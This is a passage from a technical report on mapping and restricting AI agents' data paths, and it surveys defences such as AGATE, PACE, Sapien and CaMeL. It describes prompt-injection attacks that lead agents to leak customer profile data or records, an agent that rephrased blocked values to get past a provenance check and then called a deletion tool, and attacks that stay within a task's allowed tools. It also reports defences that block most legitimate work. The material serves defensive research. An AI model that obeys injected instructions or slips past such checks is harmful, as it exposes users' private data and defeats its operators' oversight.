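Tools that run code are the hardest to label usefully. Zhao and colleagues found one that could fetch a web page, read a local file and send the file elsewhere, so it needed all three labels. NVIDIA's testers found that a tool for writing files can have the same effect as one that runs code if it can change a settings file that another program later executes. Even permission to install packages or run software tests can let an attacker run any code. A graph of a coding agent's tools reveals little, because a single tool provides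 every path. It is more useful to map the sandbox, including the files the code can open and the addresses it can contact.

### Permitted data put to forbidden use

Even a short map with correct labels doesn't show whether an agent that may read some data will use it for a purpose the rules forbid, which matters for tasks B and C. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Claws in Plain Sight*. Their August experiment gave each agent an invented customer profile with an age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The agent had to prepare a neutral product offer by filling in the values for a tool call. It was allowed to see the profile but not to put those four details into the call.

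In most sessions, the agent also received a memo from an attacker. The mildest version asked only for the customer's age, preferably as a bracket. The strongest claimed that a compliance manager required the details and had overridden the rules. The researchers combined six levels of pressure with four versions of the privacy rule and tried each combination once on each of five models, two from DeepSeek and three from Anthropic's Claude series. They counted a session as a violation if any of the four details appeared in the call.

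| Privacy rule that the model received | Sessions with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 |
| General advice to use as little data as possible | 18 of 30 |
| Ban on using the four details without authorisation | 14 of 30 |
| Ban tied to the purpose and destination, with priority over any memo | 8 of 30 |

The models broke the researchers' rule in half of the 120 sessions, including 40 of the 90 in which they had received some version of it. In the sessions with leaks, they revealed an average of 3.25 of the profile's four details. With the strictest wording, neither DeepSeek model leaked anything, but the Claude models still leaked in 8 of 18 sessions.

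The experiment was limited to synthetic profiles, and the researchers recorded the proposed calls without sending them. With one session per combination, the results can't rank the models. They also don't show how much the attacker's pressure contributed, because Dong and colleagues report violations by privacy rule, not by level of pressure, and the lowest level had no memo. Claude Haiku 4.5's figure is probably too low, because it produced a readable call in only 14 of its 24 sessions and the researchers could find violations only in readable calls. It leaked in five sessions, which is 21% of all its sessions but 36% of the readable ones.

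The agents broke the rule without leaving the permitted path, which is the important point for the worst-case objection. They had access to the profile and permission to call the tool, and the tool had fields for the four details. A map of permissions would show the same path from profile to tool whether or not the agents misused it. Removing the path would prevent the misuse, but it would also prevent the task if the product offer legitimately needed some other part of the profile.

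Task B has the same difficulty. The assistant must be able to read the customer's record and email the customer, so the path from the record to email has to stay. An email might properly quote the delivery date from the record, but it might also include an employee's private note about the customer or go to someone else.

A company could draw a finer map that specifies which field may go to which recipient for which purpose. Dong and colleagues define a permitted use similarly, by the data, its source, the purpose, the destination and the field that receives it. But the purpose and the recipient come from the user's request, so the company can write general rules in advance but can't complete the map until the request arrives.

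The objection therefore holds for an agent if every path its permissions allow is acceptable however the model uses it. Task A comes close to meeting this condition if the agent has only read_email and the application doesn't load images. The objection fails for an agent that has to read private data and write to outsiders. For task B, the map still gives the company a good reason to withhold the calendar and web search, since doing so removes eight of the twelve leak paths. The other four require a control that takes account of who asked and what they wanted to know.

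## Mapping paths from recorded runs

On a permission map, the four leak paths that task B needs look the same whether the assistant is answering a customer or sending her record to a stranger. A company can learn more by recording what the assistant does in each run and drawing the map from those records. This map shows the observed footprint, so it is usually much smaller than a map of everything the permissions allow. It can also include systems that the agent reached by getting around its permissions. But a path appears only after the agent has taken it, and only if a recorder was in place to capture it.

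### What each layer can record

| Where the recorder sits | What it records | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The context, the model's output, tool calls and their results | What a program does after a tool has started it |
| Tool gateway, a service that passes calls on to tools | Calls, arguments and results from every agent that uses it | The text that led to a call, and calls that bypass the gateway |
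| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The request behind an action, and anything on a supplier's servers |
| Network | Destinations, times and amounts of data | The content of encrypted connections, and anything that stays on the machine |

The harness gives the richest record. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) adds ten recording and control points to the OpenClaw assistant without changing its code. They cover incoming and outgoing messages, prompt construction, tool calls and sub-agent creation. PRISM is not designed to control every other program on the machine, so it may not record what an agent does through a program the agent starts.

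In an example from *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an attacker gets an agent to write a script and schedule it to run every hour. The agent exits, and an hour later the machine's own scheduler runs the script, which connects to the attacker's computer. A recorder in the harness captures the request and the scheduling but misses the connection, while one in the operating system captures the connection without the request that explains it.

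*AgentSight* (2025) combines the two by reading the agent's decrypted exchanges with the model and matching them to activity in the operating system. According to Bao and colleagues, AgentSight follows only programs that descend from the agent and relies partly on events being close together in time, so it loses track of the scheduled script. Their tool, AgentLoupe, numbers each exchange with the model and attaches that number to the files the agent then writes. A program that later opens one of those files inherits the number.

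In two staged attacks, the numbers led back to the original exchange. One attack used the scheduled script, and the other used an instruction file that was poisoned in one session and followed in a later one. Two cases are too few to show how reliable the links are, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how many are false or missing. The numbers also exist on only one machine, so if the office assistant passes a customer's record to an outside email service, the path can be traced only as far as the connection to that service.

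### Linking actions to what influenced them

A log lists events in order. A provenance graph goes further and connects each action to the content it came from. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, build such graphs from pieces of content, such as an email or a tool's result, and events, such as a tool call. A program could turn a run of task B into a graph as follows:

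1. It creates a node for each event and each piece of content.
2. It links each tool call to the result that the call produced.
3. It links each of the model's outputs to everything in the context at that moment.
4. It links two pieces of content if a value from one reappears in the other, such as an order number from the customer's record in the reply.
5. It estimates which parts of the context influenced each call.

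The nodes and most of the links come from the harness's log, and the links between matching values come from comparing text. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) builds a graph using exact text matches and cautions that they show reused wording, not cause. Exact matching would find a delivery date that the assistant copied into its reply, but would miss an employee's private note that the assistant paraphrased.

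Influence is harder to establish because the harness records only what enters the model and what comes out. Everything in the context enters the model, including emails that make no difference to the output, so a log alone connects every earlier item to every later call. Saying that a customer's note caused a web search means that the assistant would not have searched without the note, but nobody observed a run without it. Wang and colleagues therefore classify this kind of influence as always inferred.

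A team can test whether the note influenced the assistant by repeating the run with the note removed. Because agents vary between runs, the team needs several runs with the note and several without. If the assistant searches in nine of ten runs with the note and one of ten without it, the note very probably affects whether the assistant searches. The team can still only infer what happened in the original run.

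Asking a model why it took a step does not reliably reveal the cause, because its explanation is more text that it generated. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions. Some causes do appear directly in a log, such as when the harness starts a step because a message has arrived.

An input can influence an action without justifying it. For example, a false note in memory can cause the assistant to issue a refund without giving it a valid reason to do so. Someone investigating the refund needs to know both what prompted it and whether anyone with authority had approved it.

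### AGATE

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses provenance to assess tool calls before the harness executes them, and keeps the evidence for later investigation. It divides an agent's deployment into three layers: the model's context, the harness, and the host's assets, which include files, credentials, running programs and outside destinations. AGATE works in the harness, where it can observe a proposed call and, on some platforms, block it.

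AGATE trusts the limits the operator has set outside the conversation and the approval events the harness issues. It also has to trust its own code and records, the parts of the harness it depends on, and the access controls that protect them. It does not accept text in the context as an approval, so a line in a memory file saying that the user has approved all future refunds gives the assistant no authority.

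AGATE applies three tests to a call, without using a language model to decide:

- **Authority:** the operator's rules or a valid approval must cover the call. By default, an approval lasts 30 minutes and allows three uses, and it applies only to the exact values that the user approved. Approval for a £20 refund does not cover a £30 one.
- **Origin:** AGATE stores fingerprints of 12-character stretches of text that the agent reads. It looks for the same stretches in the parts of a call that send or write something, then checks whether that content may go to that destination.
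- **Form:** AGATE refuses calls that match any of six known dangerous patterns.

The researchers ran harmless versions of 63 attack scenarios twice on each of two platforms, DeepSeek Harness and OpenCode, for 252 runs. For every scenario on both platforms, the graph rebuilt from stored events matched the one AGATE had built live. This shows that the software is consistent, but not that the graph is complete, because an event that AGATE never recorded would be missing from both versions.

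The researchers also checked how complete the recordings were, using a list they had made of the stages they expected in 53 scenarios. AGATE recorded 334 of 376 stages on DeepSeek Harness and 328 of 376 on OpenCode, so 11% and 13% were missing. Some never happened because a rule or the model stopped them, while others happened where AGATE could not record them. In a separate audit of OpenClaw, all 37 tool calls had matching entries in the host's own records, but the recorder captured no event for one effect that occurred about 25 seconds after its tool had finished.

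An agent also got around the test of origin in a mailbox-cleaning task. AGATE blocked one of its calls because the contents matched registered text, but the agent rewrote the values, and a later call to the permanent-deletion tool went through. The tool was a dummy, so no real mail was deleted. Translation or paraphrase could defeat the matching in the same way.

The same test also led AGATE to refuse at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five of the eight refusals came from legitimate reuse of content, which is hard to avoid when the job is to move text between files. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of these tasks failed as a result, so the effect on users is unclear.

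### Estimating the paths that are missing

Suppose the company has recorded 1,000 runs of the office assistant and sorted them by path. Some paths occur hundreds of times, and 40 occur only once. The Good-Turing estimate, which dates from 1953, gives the probability that the next run will take a path that is not yet on the map:

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{40}{1{,}000} = 4\%$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs and $f_1$ is the number of paths that occurred exactly once.

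To see why this works, remove one run and ask whether its path would have surprised someone who had seen only the other 999. It would have if that path occurred only once, which is true of 40 runs. In symbols, if path $i$ has probability $p_i$, the average value of the estimate is

$$E\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

Each term is the probability that $n-1$ runs all miss path $i$ and the next run takes it.

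Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to software testing in *STADS* after noticing that ecologists face the same problem with undiscovered species. He used a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs, on a library that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths through the code had been taken exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that probability had fallen to about 8 in 10 million.

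The assistant's 4% is far higher. At 200 runs a day, about eight would take a path that the company has never recorded. A related formula from ecology estimates how many paths are missing. If 16 paths occurred exactly twice, the number still unseen is roughly

$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{40^2}{2 \times 16} = 50$$

where $f_2$ is the number of paths that occurred twice.

These figures depend on what counts as a different path. If an email to each new customer counts as a new path, almost every run is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. If only the tool names count, the estimate looks reassuringly low because it leaves out who receives each email. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect in another setting, where treating paraphrases as separate items increases the number of items seen once.

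Chance adds uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that the true probability of a new item differs from its average by at most $\sqrt{\ln(4/\gamma)/n}$, where $\gamma$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 runs and a 5% risk, this limit is 6.6 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. The guarantee has to hold for any mixture of paths, so the actual error will often be smaller.

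A team that checks the estimate after every run and stops when it falls below 1% may also stop during a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit that remains valid however often the team checks it. The paper counts new types of failure instead of new paths. On records of real coding agents, its limit was tighter than one based on Good-Turing, even when the Good-Turing limit allowed for only a single check.

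The basic version of their method assumes that tasks arrive independently and that the mix of tasks stays the same. An assistant with memory can break this assumption, because a note saved in one run may affect the next. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) recommends restoring a program to the same state before each test. A company can do that in a test environment, but in ordinary work the assistant has to build on what it saved the day before.

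### Why the estimate does not limit attacks

The 4% applies to a run drawn from the same mixture of tasks as the first 1,000, and most of those were ordinary customer messages. An attacker chooses the message. Let $N$ be the set of paths that are not yet on the map, $p_i$ the probability of path $i$ in ordinary use, and $q_i$ its probability when an attacker writes the input. The two totals are

$$P(N) = \sum_{i \in N} p_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q(N) = \sum_{i \in N} q_i$$

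The estimate describes $P(N)$ and puts no limit on $Q(N)$. Suppose a hidden instruction reliably makes the assistant put a customer's record into a web search. Ordinary customers may never write anything like it, so the path adds almost nothing to $P(N)$, but $Q(N)$ is close to 1 for an attacker who has found the wording.

Li, Hays and colleagues extend their method to cases where the mix of tasks in testing differs from the mix after release, but the developer has to know how the two differ. A company doesn't know what attackers will send, so it can't adjust a record of normal use to account for attacks, even if that record is perfect.

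### Attacking the agent to extend the map

Adversarial testing fills part of this gap. A team writes hostile emails, web pages and customer notes, runs the agent on them in a test environment, and adds to the map any path that leads to harm. The team should also record which wording worked and which tools were available, because a path may exist only with certain wording or tools.

Zhang and colleagues collected 153 attack records, most of them from agents without AGATE. In one scenario, routine maintenance notes told the agent to copy a value from a file into a public internet address record, where an outsider could read it. Agents on both platforms prepared the update. Nothing in the request looked like an attack, and a log of normal maintenance might never have shown a value being copied from that file to that record.

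Wording also seemed to matter. Agents carried out the attack in 12 of 46 runs when its purpose was visible in the text, and in 23 of 52 when routine wording hid the purpose. The two groups of runs used different scenarios and different ways of judging the results, so wording may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the difference is a good reason to test the same path with several wordings.

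A failed attack is weak evidence that a path is closed. Zhang and colleagues tried 20 further attack ideas once on each platform, and six failed on both. Elsewhere in their study, repeating a test reversed some differences that single runs had shown between platforms. If attempts are independent, even 300 failures in a row would support only 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, and an attacker can keep trying.

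Dijkstra, a computer scientist, observed in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Böhme argues that it can also show their absence with a measurable likelihood, but he limits that claim to inputs his fuzzer can generate. After a week and 973 million inputs, the fuzzer had found no crash in the image library and had covered an estimated 99.7% of the paths it could reach. A different fuzzer might reach other paths. Similarly, a team that tests an agent only with hostile emails learns little about how the agent handles hostile calendar invitations.

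Testers also have to recognise harm when it happens. If their software checks only for emails to outside addresses, it will record a leak through a web search as a safe run. A repair can also shift the risk to other tools. In one OpenClaw deployment, the number of attack chains that worked through reading tools rose from three to eight after the operators restricted the agent's ability to run commands. The two counts were not based on the same attacks, but the rise suggests that teams should test again after each repair.

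### Thirty days of baseline data

A baseline is a record of normal behaviour that a monitoring system compares with new activity. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute recommend recording the riskiest agents first and collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning detection rules. Help Net Security points out that these agents keep running while the data accumulates.

A month of recorded runs is a sensible start for frequent tasks. At 200 runs a day, the company would have 6,000 runs, enough to learn what answering a customer usually looks like. But if only 1% of requests are refunds, it would have 60 runs of task C. If six of those each took a path that occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next run would take a new path would still be 10%. A task that somebody requests once a quarter has about a one in three chance of appearing in the month's runs.

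The agent may also change before the month ends. If the company adds a tool on day 20, only the runs from the last ten or so days show the agent it now has. AWS warns that model updates, revised prompts and new tools can each introduce new failures. AWS's *Agentic security* recommends "living baselines" that adapt as agents evolve. These would adjust to a legitimate change, but they could also gradually include a patient attacker's activity as normal. A fixed baseline could include it too, if the attacker was already active during the first month.

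Counting runs makes more sense than counting days. The company could keep a separate baseline for each task and restart it when the model, the prompt or a relevant tool changes. It would keep recording runs until the estimated chance of a new path was low enough for that task, which might take two days for task B and several months for task C. Neither Help Net Security nor AWS cites a test showing that 30 days is enough. AWS sells monitoring services, and the SANS Institute marks the AWS session at its related event as sponsored.

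The same guidance proposes measuring attack surface minutes, the time a vulnerability stays exploitable before controls contain it. This is useful for comparing response times. A vulnerability that appears just after a weekly scan can stay open for 10,080 minutes before the next one, whereas continuous monitoring might close it in ten. But minutes are a poor measure of harm when an agent can send a customer's record in less than a second. The company also can't count the minutes for a path nobody has discovered.

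The assistant's tendency to follow hidden instructions has no complete repair, so a count of the time until repair would never end. The company could instead count the time during which the assistant has access to both untrusted text and send_email. If it has both only while answering customers, and it answers 50 a day at two minutes each, the total is 100 minutes a day, compared with 1,440 if it always has both.

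### Private logs, delays and late warnings

Rittenhouse and Johnson advise sending every prompt, tool call and response to storage that nobody can alter. For the office assistant, that storage would hold customers' records and the user's email, so a thief who reached it could read them without deceiving the agent. Permanent storage also makes it harder to delete a customer's data on request. AGATE masks sensitive keys before storing its records, which reduces this risk but can remove details that an investigator needs.

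Ordinary logs can be altered. PRISM chains its audit records together so that a later check can detect tampering, though the check cannot reveal events that the recorder never captured. Wang and colleagues found no mention of such protection in the descriptions of the monitoring systems they reviewed.

Recording also slows the agent a little. On average over five runs, AgentLoupe added 4.5% to the time a coding agent took to study a code repository and 8.0% to the time it took to write a program. Zhang and colleagues found that AGATE can rebuild a graph of 5,033 events afterwards in 0.24 seconds, but they didn't measure how long it delays a live call.

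More seriously, a recorder that cannot refuse calls can report harm only after it has happened. Zhang and colleagues tested AGATE in 12 business scenarios. On OpenCode, where AGATE could record calls but not refuse them, the call they were watching for occurred at least once in every scenario. On DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could refuse calls, that call occurred in two scenarios and was legitimate in one of them. This comparison is weak evidence that refusing calls helps, because the instruction carrying each scenario's content reached OpenCode but not DeepSeek Harness in those rounds.

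The company could stop any run that leaves the recorded paths, but that would interrupt 4% of runs, or about eight a day, nearly all of them ordinary. This rule would also miss an attack that follows a recorded path, such as an email that quotes one customer's record to another.

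## Limiting each task's access so that the map holds

A company can use software to block every tool call a task doesn't need, rather than wait for paths to appear in a log. The list of permitted calls then serves as the map. As long as the blocking works, this map covers every tool call the assistant can make during the task, and it stays short because it covers only one task. But a person or program still has to work out what the task needs, and any mistake there carries over into the map.

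### Withholding tools until a task needs them

Iyer and Babu, whose ratings gave the office assistant its risk-weighted tool counts, developed those ratings for a method called risk-aware causal gating. Each tool has a contract that lists the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its cost, its risk rating and any authorisation it requires. For example, send_email requires a confirmed recipient. At each step of a task, the gating program works as follows:

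1. It searches for the best chain of tools from the facts established so far to the user's goal.
2. It selects the tools that could come next on that chain.
3. It removes any medium- or high-risk tool that lacks its authorisation.
4. If no tools remain, it offers the lowest-risk tool that can obtain a missing authorisation, such as one that asks the user to confirm the recipient.
5. If there is no such tool, it stops and asks for help.

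The best chain is the one with the lowest score:

$$score(\pi) = \sum_{i \in \pi} c_i + \lambda \sum_{i \in \pi} risk(i)$$

Here $\pi$ is a chain of tools, $c_i$ is the amount tool $i$ adds to the score apart from its risk (1 in the experiments), and $risk(i)$ is 0, 1 or 4 as before. The company chooses $\lambda$ according to how much it wants to avoid risky tools. At the default value of 2, one high-risk tool adds as much to the score as eight extra steps, so the program will choose a much longer chain to avoid it.

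Iyer and Babu tested the method on their own benchmark, with 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before anyone had authorised it. They attacked each of these tasks with three differently worded instructions to send, share or delete something, hidden in an email or file. The agent was a script that obeyed a hidden instruction whenever the necessary tool was available.

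| Tools available to the agent | Unauthorised risky tools shown, per task | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 76.16 | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's keywords | 5.51 | 100% |
| Any tool that could run at that step | 3.11 | 75% |
| The next tools on a path to the goal | 0.11 | 25% |
| The same, with risk gating | 0 | 0% |

The agent completed every ordinary task in all five conditions. But when Iyer and Babu lowered $\lambda$ to 0.5, the gated agent failed half the tasks that required authorisation, because the program chose a short route through a dangerous tool and then withheld it.

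They also replaced the script with seven real models, including Claude Opus 4, Amazon's Nova Premier and GPT-OSS 120B. Risk gating reduced successful attacks from 25% to zero for every model, and all seven completed every task that required authorisation. The identical figures probably reflect the test's design more than the models. A quarter of the 80 tasks contained a dangerous shortcut, and where possible the harness forced the model to choose one of the tools it was shown, so the model had little opportunity to refuse a dangerous one. The test confirms that a model can't call a tool the harness withholds, but it doesn't show how often attacks would succeed in a real office.

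The method also depends on who can grant authorisation. When Iyer and Babu let the attacker's text set the authorisation facts, attacks succeeded 25% of the time, the same rate as without risk gating. Some of the benchmark's rules seem too generous. For example, reading an email counts as approval to delete it.

### Task B with gated tools

Suppose a customer emails to ask when her order will arrive, and the user asks the assistant to answer. Under the company's rules, create_draft requires an identified customer, and send_email requires the user to confirm the recipient.

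| Point in the task | What the harness knows from trusted steps | Tools the model can call |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for an answer to a message | Which message the user selected | read_email |
| The assistant has read the message | The sender's address belongs to a customer | read_customer_record |
| The assistant has read the record | The sender's address belongs to a customer | create_draft |
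| The assistant has saved a draft | A draft exists, but the recipient is unconfirmed | None; the harness shows the user the draft and the address |
| The user presses "send" | The recipient is confirmed | send_email |
| The assistant has sent the email | The task is complete | None |

The weighted sum of risky tools is 1 while the assistant writes the draft, 4 while it sends the email, and 0 the rest of the time. If all eight tools are available throughout, the sum stays at 10.

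Suppose the message also contains a hidden instruction to find another customer's record and send it to an outside address. The assistant can't put the record into a web search, because search_web never becomes available. But it could still open the wrong customer's record, since gating controls which tools appear, not the values the model passes to them. After the user presses "send", the model could also try to send a different message to a different address.

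The company therefore has to restrict the values as well. The harness could allow access only to the sender's own record, and send only the exact draft the user approved, to the address the user approved. The draft might still contain an employee's private note about the customer, so the user has to read the draft before approving it.

### Policies written for each task

A task policy can restrict both the tools an agent uses and the values it passes to them. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) describes Conseca, in which a language model writes a policy when a request arrives, using the request, the tool documentation and context that the developer trusts. Ordinary code checks each proposed action against the policy. If the code blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason so that the agent can try something else or ask the user.

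*Progent* (2025) lets a model change the rules during the task. After a tool call, the model uses the result to determine whether the agent needs different access. This can help when the task turns out to require another tool, but the result may contain an attacker's text, which could influence the model that writes the rules.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, tries to avoid this problem by showing the policy-writing model only the user's request and the tool documentation. The policy can still refer to facts the agent will learn later. For example, a user might ask the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. A simple list of allowed tools would have to permit payments of any amount to any account. A Sapien policy can require the agent to read the transactions first, then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount that appear in them.

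In Sapien's notation, a simplified policy for task B could look like this:

```
read_email@message . search_web* .
read_customer_record(customer=PREDICATE(is_sender)) .
create_draft . send_email(to=PREDICATE(is_sender))
```

A dot means "then", and an asterisk means "any number of times, including none". The label @message stores the email, and is_sender is a short piece of code that compares a value with the email's sender. This policy allows web searches only before the assistant opens the customer's record, so a search can't leak the record. The assistant also can't open another customer's record or send the answer to anyone except the sender.

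Sometimes the user asks the agent to follow instructions that it hasn't read yet, such as a to-do list on a web page. The policy can then contain a gap, which Sapien fills with new rules after the agent has read the list. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this respects the user's wishes, because the user chose to delegate the task to that page. But if an attacker can edit the page, the new rules will permit the attacker's tasks too.

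Sapien also assumes that tools behave as their documentation describes. This is reasonable for the company's own tools but less so for tools that a web page supplies, because the page's owner writes the descriptions. A misleading description could reach the policy-writing model even if that model never reads an email or a search result.

### Planning before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, a defence from 2025, goes further by fixing the whole plan in advance. According to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL turns the user's request into a program and controls how data moves while the program runs. For task B, the program might open the message, read the sender's record, ask a model for a reply and send it to the sender. Hidden instructions could still affect the reply's wording, but they couldn't add a step to the program.

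The system can also track where each value came from. If a draft contains text from a customer's record, a rule can block the assistant from sending it to anyone but that customer. This is stricter than checking whether the assistant may use send_email, because it depends on what the email contains.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewing a tool in advance may not provide enough evidence, so it checks each call just before it runs. In the paper's example, two mail tools have the same code, which sends whatever text the model supplies. One tool's instructions tell the model to use a fixed template, while the other's tell it to copy a password into the message. A reviewer who looks only at the code and interface can't tell the tools apart, but a check just before sending can examine the actual message.

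PACE makes two checks. The path check looks for a connection between private or untrusted content and a harmful action. It recognises private text in several encodings, but it can miss a paraphrase, a translation or text that an agent has split into fragments. The authority check derives permissions from the user's authenticated request and compares the call's effects with them. These permissions can limit purpose, data, values, spending and duration.

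Li, Wang and colleagues compared PACE with other defences on eight benchmarks and three recent models. PACE had the lowest attack rate in 62 of 79 comparisons, tied for the lowest in 14, and had a higher rate than another defence in three. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the most effective type of attack succeeded between 48% and 100% of the time without a defence, depending on the model, and between 0% and 8% with PACE.

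The researchers also tried 30 attacks that adapted to the defence. Of these, 21 succeeded against an undefended agent and none against PACE. With only 30 attacks, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as about 11%, and the researchers tried these attacks on only one model.

PACE guarantees that it will break every harmful path it can represent, but this guarantee does not cover the tested version, in which a call that fails the path check can still go ahead if it passes the authority check. This exception makes the agent much more useful. With only the path check switched on, the agent completed 13.6% of a sample of AgentDojo tasks and none of a sample from AgentDyn, a benchmark by Li, Wen and colleagues. On the AgentDyn sample, the path check found a connection to cut in about 88% of the recorded calls, so enforcing every cut would have stopped most of the work.

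### Credentials that end with the task

These mechanisms work only if every call goes through the software that checks it. If an agent finds another route to the customer database, the database itself must refuse access. The short-lived credentials that OpenAI recommends let it do that. In task B, they could work as follows:

1. When the user makes the request, the company's system issues a task token. The token records the permitted purpose and is tied to the user and the running copy of the assistant.
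2. When the assistant needs the customer's record, the harness exchanges the task token for a short-lived credential that can only read from the customer database.
3. When it is time to send the answer, the harness obtains a separate credential for the mail service.
4. If the task turns out to need more access, the work pauses until a person or a policy approves it.
5. When the task ends, the temporary credentials expire.

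Somebody who steals the database credential can't use it to send email or issue refunds, but they may still be able to open every customer's record unless the database can limit a credential to one customer. How narrow a task's access can be therefore depends partly on what each service supports.

Another service may still accept the credentials an assistant has already obtained after the assistant is stopped. Work already under way may also continue after those credentials are cancelled. OpenAI therefore advises companies to make sure they can both stop the assistant and cancel its credentials.

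OpenAI's guide reports no measurements of how well this works or how much it slows agents down. It cites *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. OpenAI describes the draft as work in progress by individual authors, not an IETF standard. Until suppliers agree on a standard, a company may have to build much of the exchange between services itself.

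### Tasks that change as the agent reads

All these methods require working out what a task needs, but sometimes nobody can tell until the agent has started. In task B, the user's request is the same whether or not the answer turns out to require a web search.

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 97 tasks and 629 security tests, along with several early defences. One was a tool filter, in which a model chooses the tools a request needs before the agent starts and withholds the rest. Li, Wen and colleagues report that agents with the filter still completed many of the tasks, but that only six of the 97 required the agent to change its plan because of something it read.

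They built AgentDyn to test agents on such tasks. Each of its 60 tasks includes helpful instructions from outside sources and requires the agent to adjust its plan. For example, a user might mention only a purchase, but the shop asks the agent to log in with a code sent by email. The agent then needs access to the mailbox to finish. The results below are for GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
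|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Tool filter | 8% | 4% |
| Progent | 7% | 2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

The filter often removed tools that the agent needed later. CaMeL's fixed programs couldn't adapt to what the agent read. Progent could change its rules, but it often assigned the wrong access when there were many tools, and the errors accumulated until it blocked almost everything useful. Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 25% of the tasks with it and 52% without it. The low attack rates in the table are not very reassuring, because an agent that can do almost nothing gives an attacker little to misuse.

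Models newer than GPT-4o didn't solve the problem for CaMeL. When Li, Wang and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDyn with recent models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, it completed at most 3.75% of the tasks. A company might do better by letting the assistant ask the user for more access. Li, Wen and colleagues told their agents not to ask for confirmation, because agents that asked would stop working in the automated test.

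### Attacks that use the task's own tools

Even a perfect tool list can't stop an attack that needs only the tools on it. To measure this problem, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent, then checked whether the policy still allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This is a harder test than sending hostile text to a model, which might ignore it.

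On AgentDojo, a simple list of allowed tools blocked 83% to 87% of attacks, depending on the model that wrote it. Sapien's more detailed policies blocked 93% to 95%. Attacks on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, were harder to block because the researchers designed them to use the task's own tools and data. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the tool list blocked 32% of these attacks and Sapien blocked 65%.

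Most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of what the agent wrote. In one Toolathlon task, the agent has to plan a student's walking route, and the attacker wants the route to pass through dangerous construction zones. In another, it has to summarise interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to turn a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. In both attacks, the agent writes to the correct file with the correct tool. Similarly, a hijacked office assistant could put false information in an email sent only to the customer.

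Sapien can use a second model to check whether an email accurately summarises a document. This may catch some attacks, but the second model also reads untrusted text, so an attacker could deceive it. Tiffany and colleagues assumed in their security test that an attacker could always do this, and their figures therefore exclude any protection these checks might provide in practice.

### Mistakes in model-written policies

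A policy can also be wrong without any attack. One of Sapien's policies checked for "London Luxury Hotel", the name the user had given, but the hotel was listed in the database as "London Luxury", so the policy blocked legitimate work. Other policies were too loose. Some limited the agent to a code repository but not to a specific file, so an attacker could change other files there. Imprecise policies like these accounted for 16% of the successful attacks on Toolathlon.

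A tool list can also be stricter than a more detailed policy. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The model that wrote the tool list left out send_email because the user hadn't mentioned sending anything, and the task failed because the to-do list required a reply. Sapien allowed a reply only after the agent had read the to-do list, and only to the person who had sent it.

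In *Environment Steering* (2026), researchers used a model to write task-specific rules for data and checked them by hand, but still expected some to be too strict and others too loose. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tests policies that its researchers refined during development separately from policies written by models. It treats the refined policies as an upper limit on performance, not as a practical way to choose policies. A company that relies on results from the refined policies could expect too much from a system that has to write its own.

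*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Conseca's design implicitly assumes that the policy writer is safe, which weakens the security guarantee. A hijacked agent could also look for a harmful plan that the rules permit, and strict enforcement would not stop it.

Better training may lead agents to use fewer unnecessary permissions. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, a trained agent acted safely in all 1,020 runs of tasks from families it had not seen in training, compared with 689 for the original model. The researchers chose the most stable of three training runs, so an agent from another training run might do worse. Training changes only what an agent tends to do, so a company would still need software that blocks calls outside the task.

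### What enforcement costs

The table shows how often agents completed their tasks with and without each defence. Li, Wang and colleagues measured the CaMeL and PACE results, all with Qwen-3.8-27B, and Tiffany and colleagues measured Sapien's. The benchmarks differ, so readers can't use the table to rank all three defences.

| Defence | Test | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
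|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 63% | 35% |
| PACE | AgentDojo | 63% | 60% |
| PACE | AgentDyn | 63% | 61% |
| PACE | A smaller sample from AgentDyn | 67% | 33% |
| Sapien | 20 Toolathlon tasks, each with four models | 56% | 54% |

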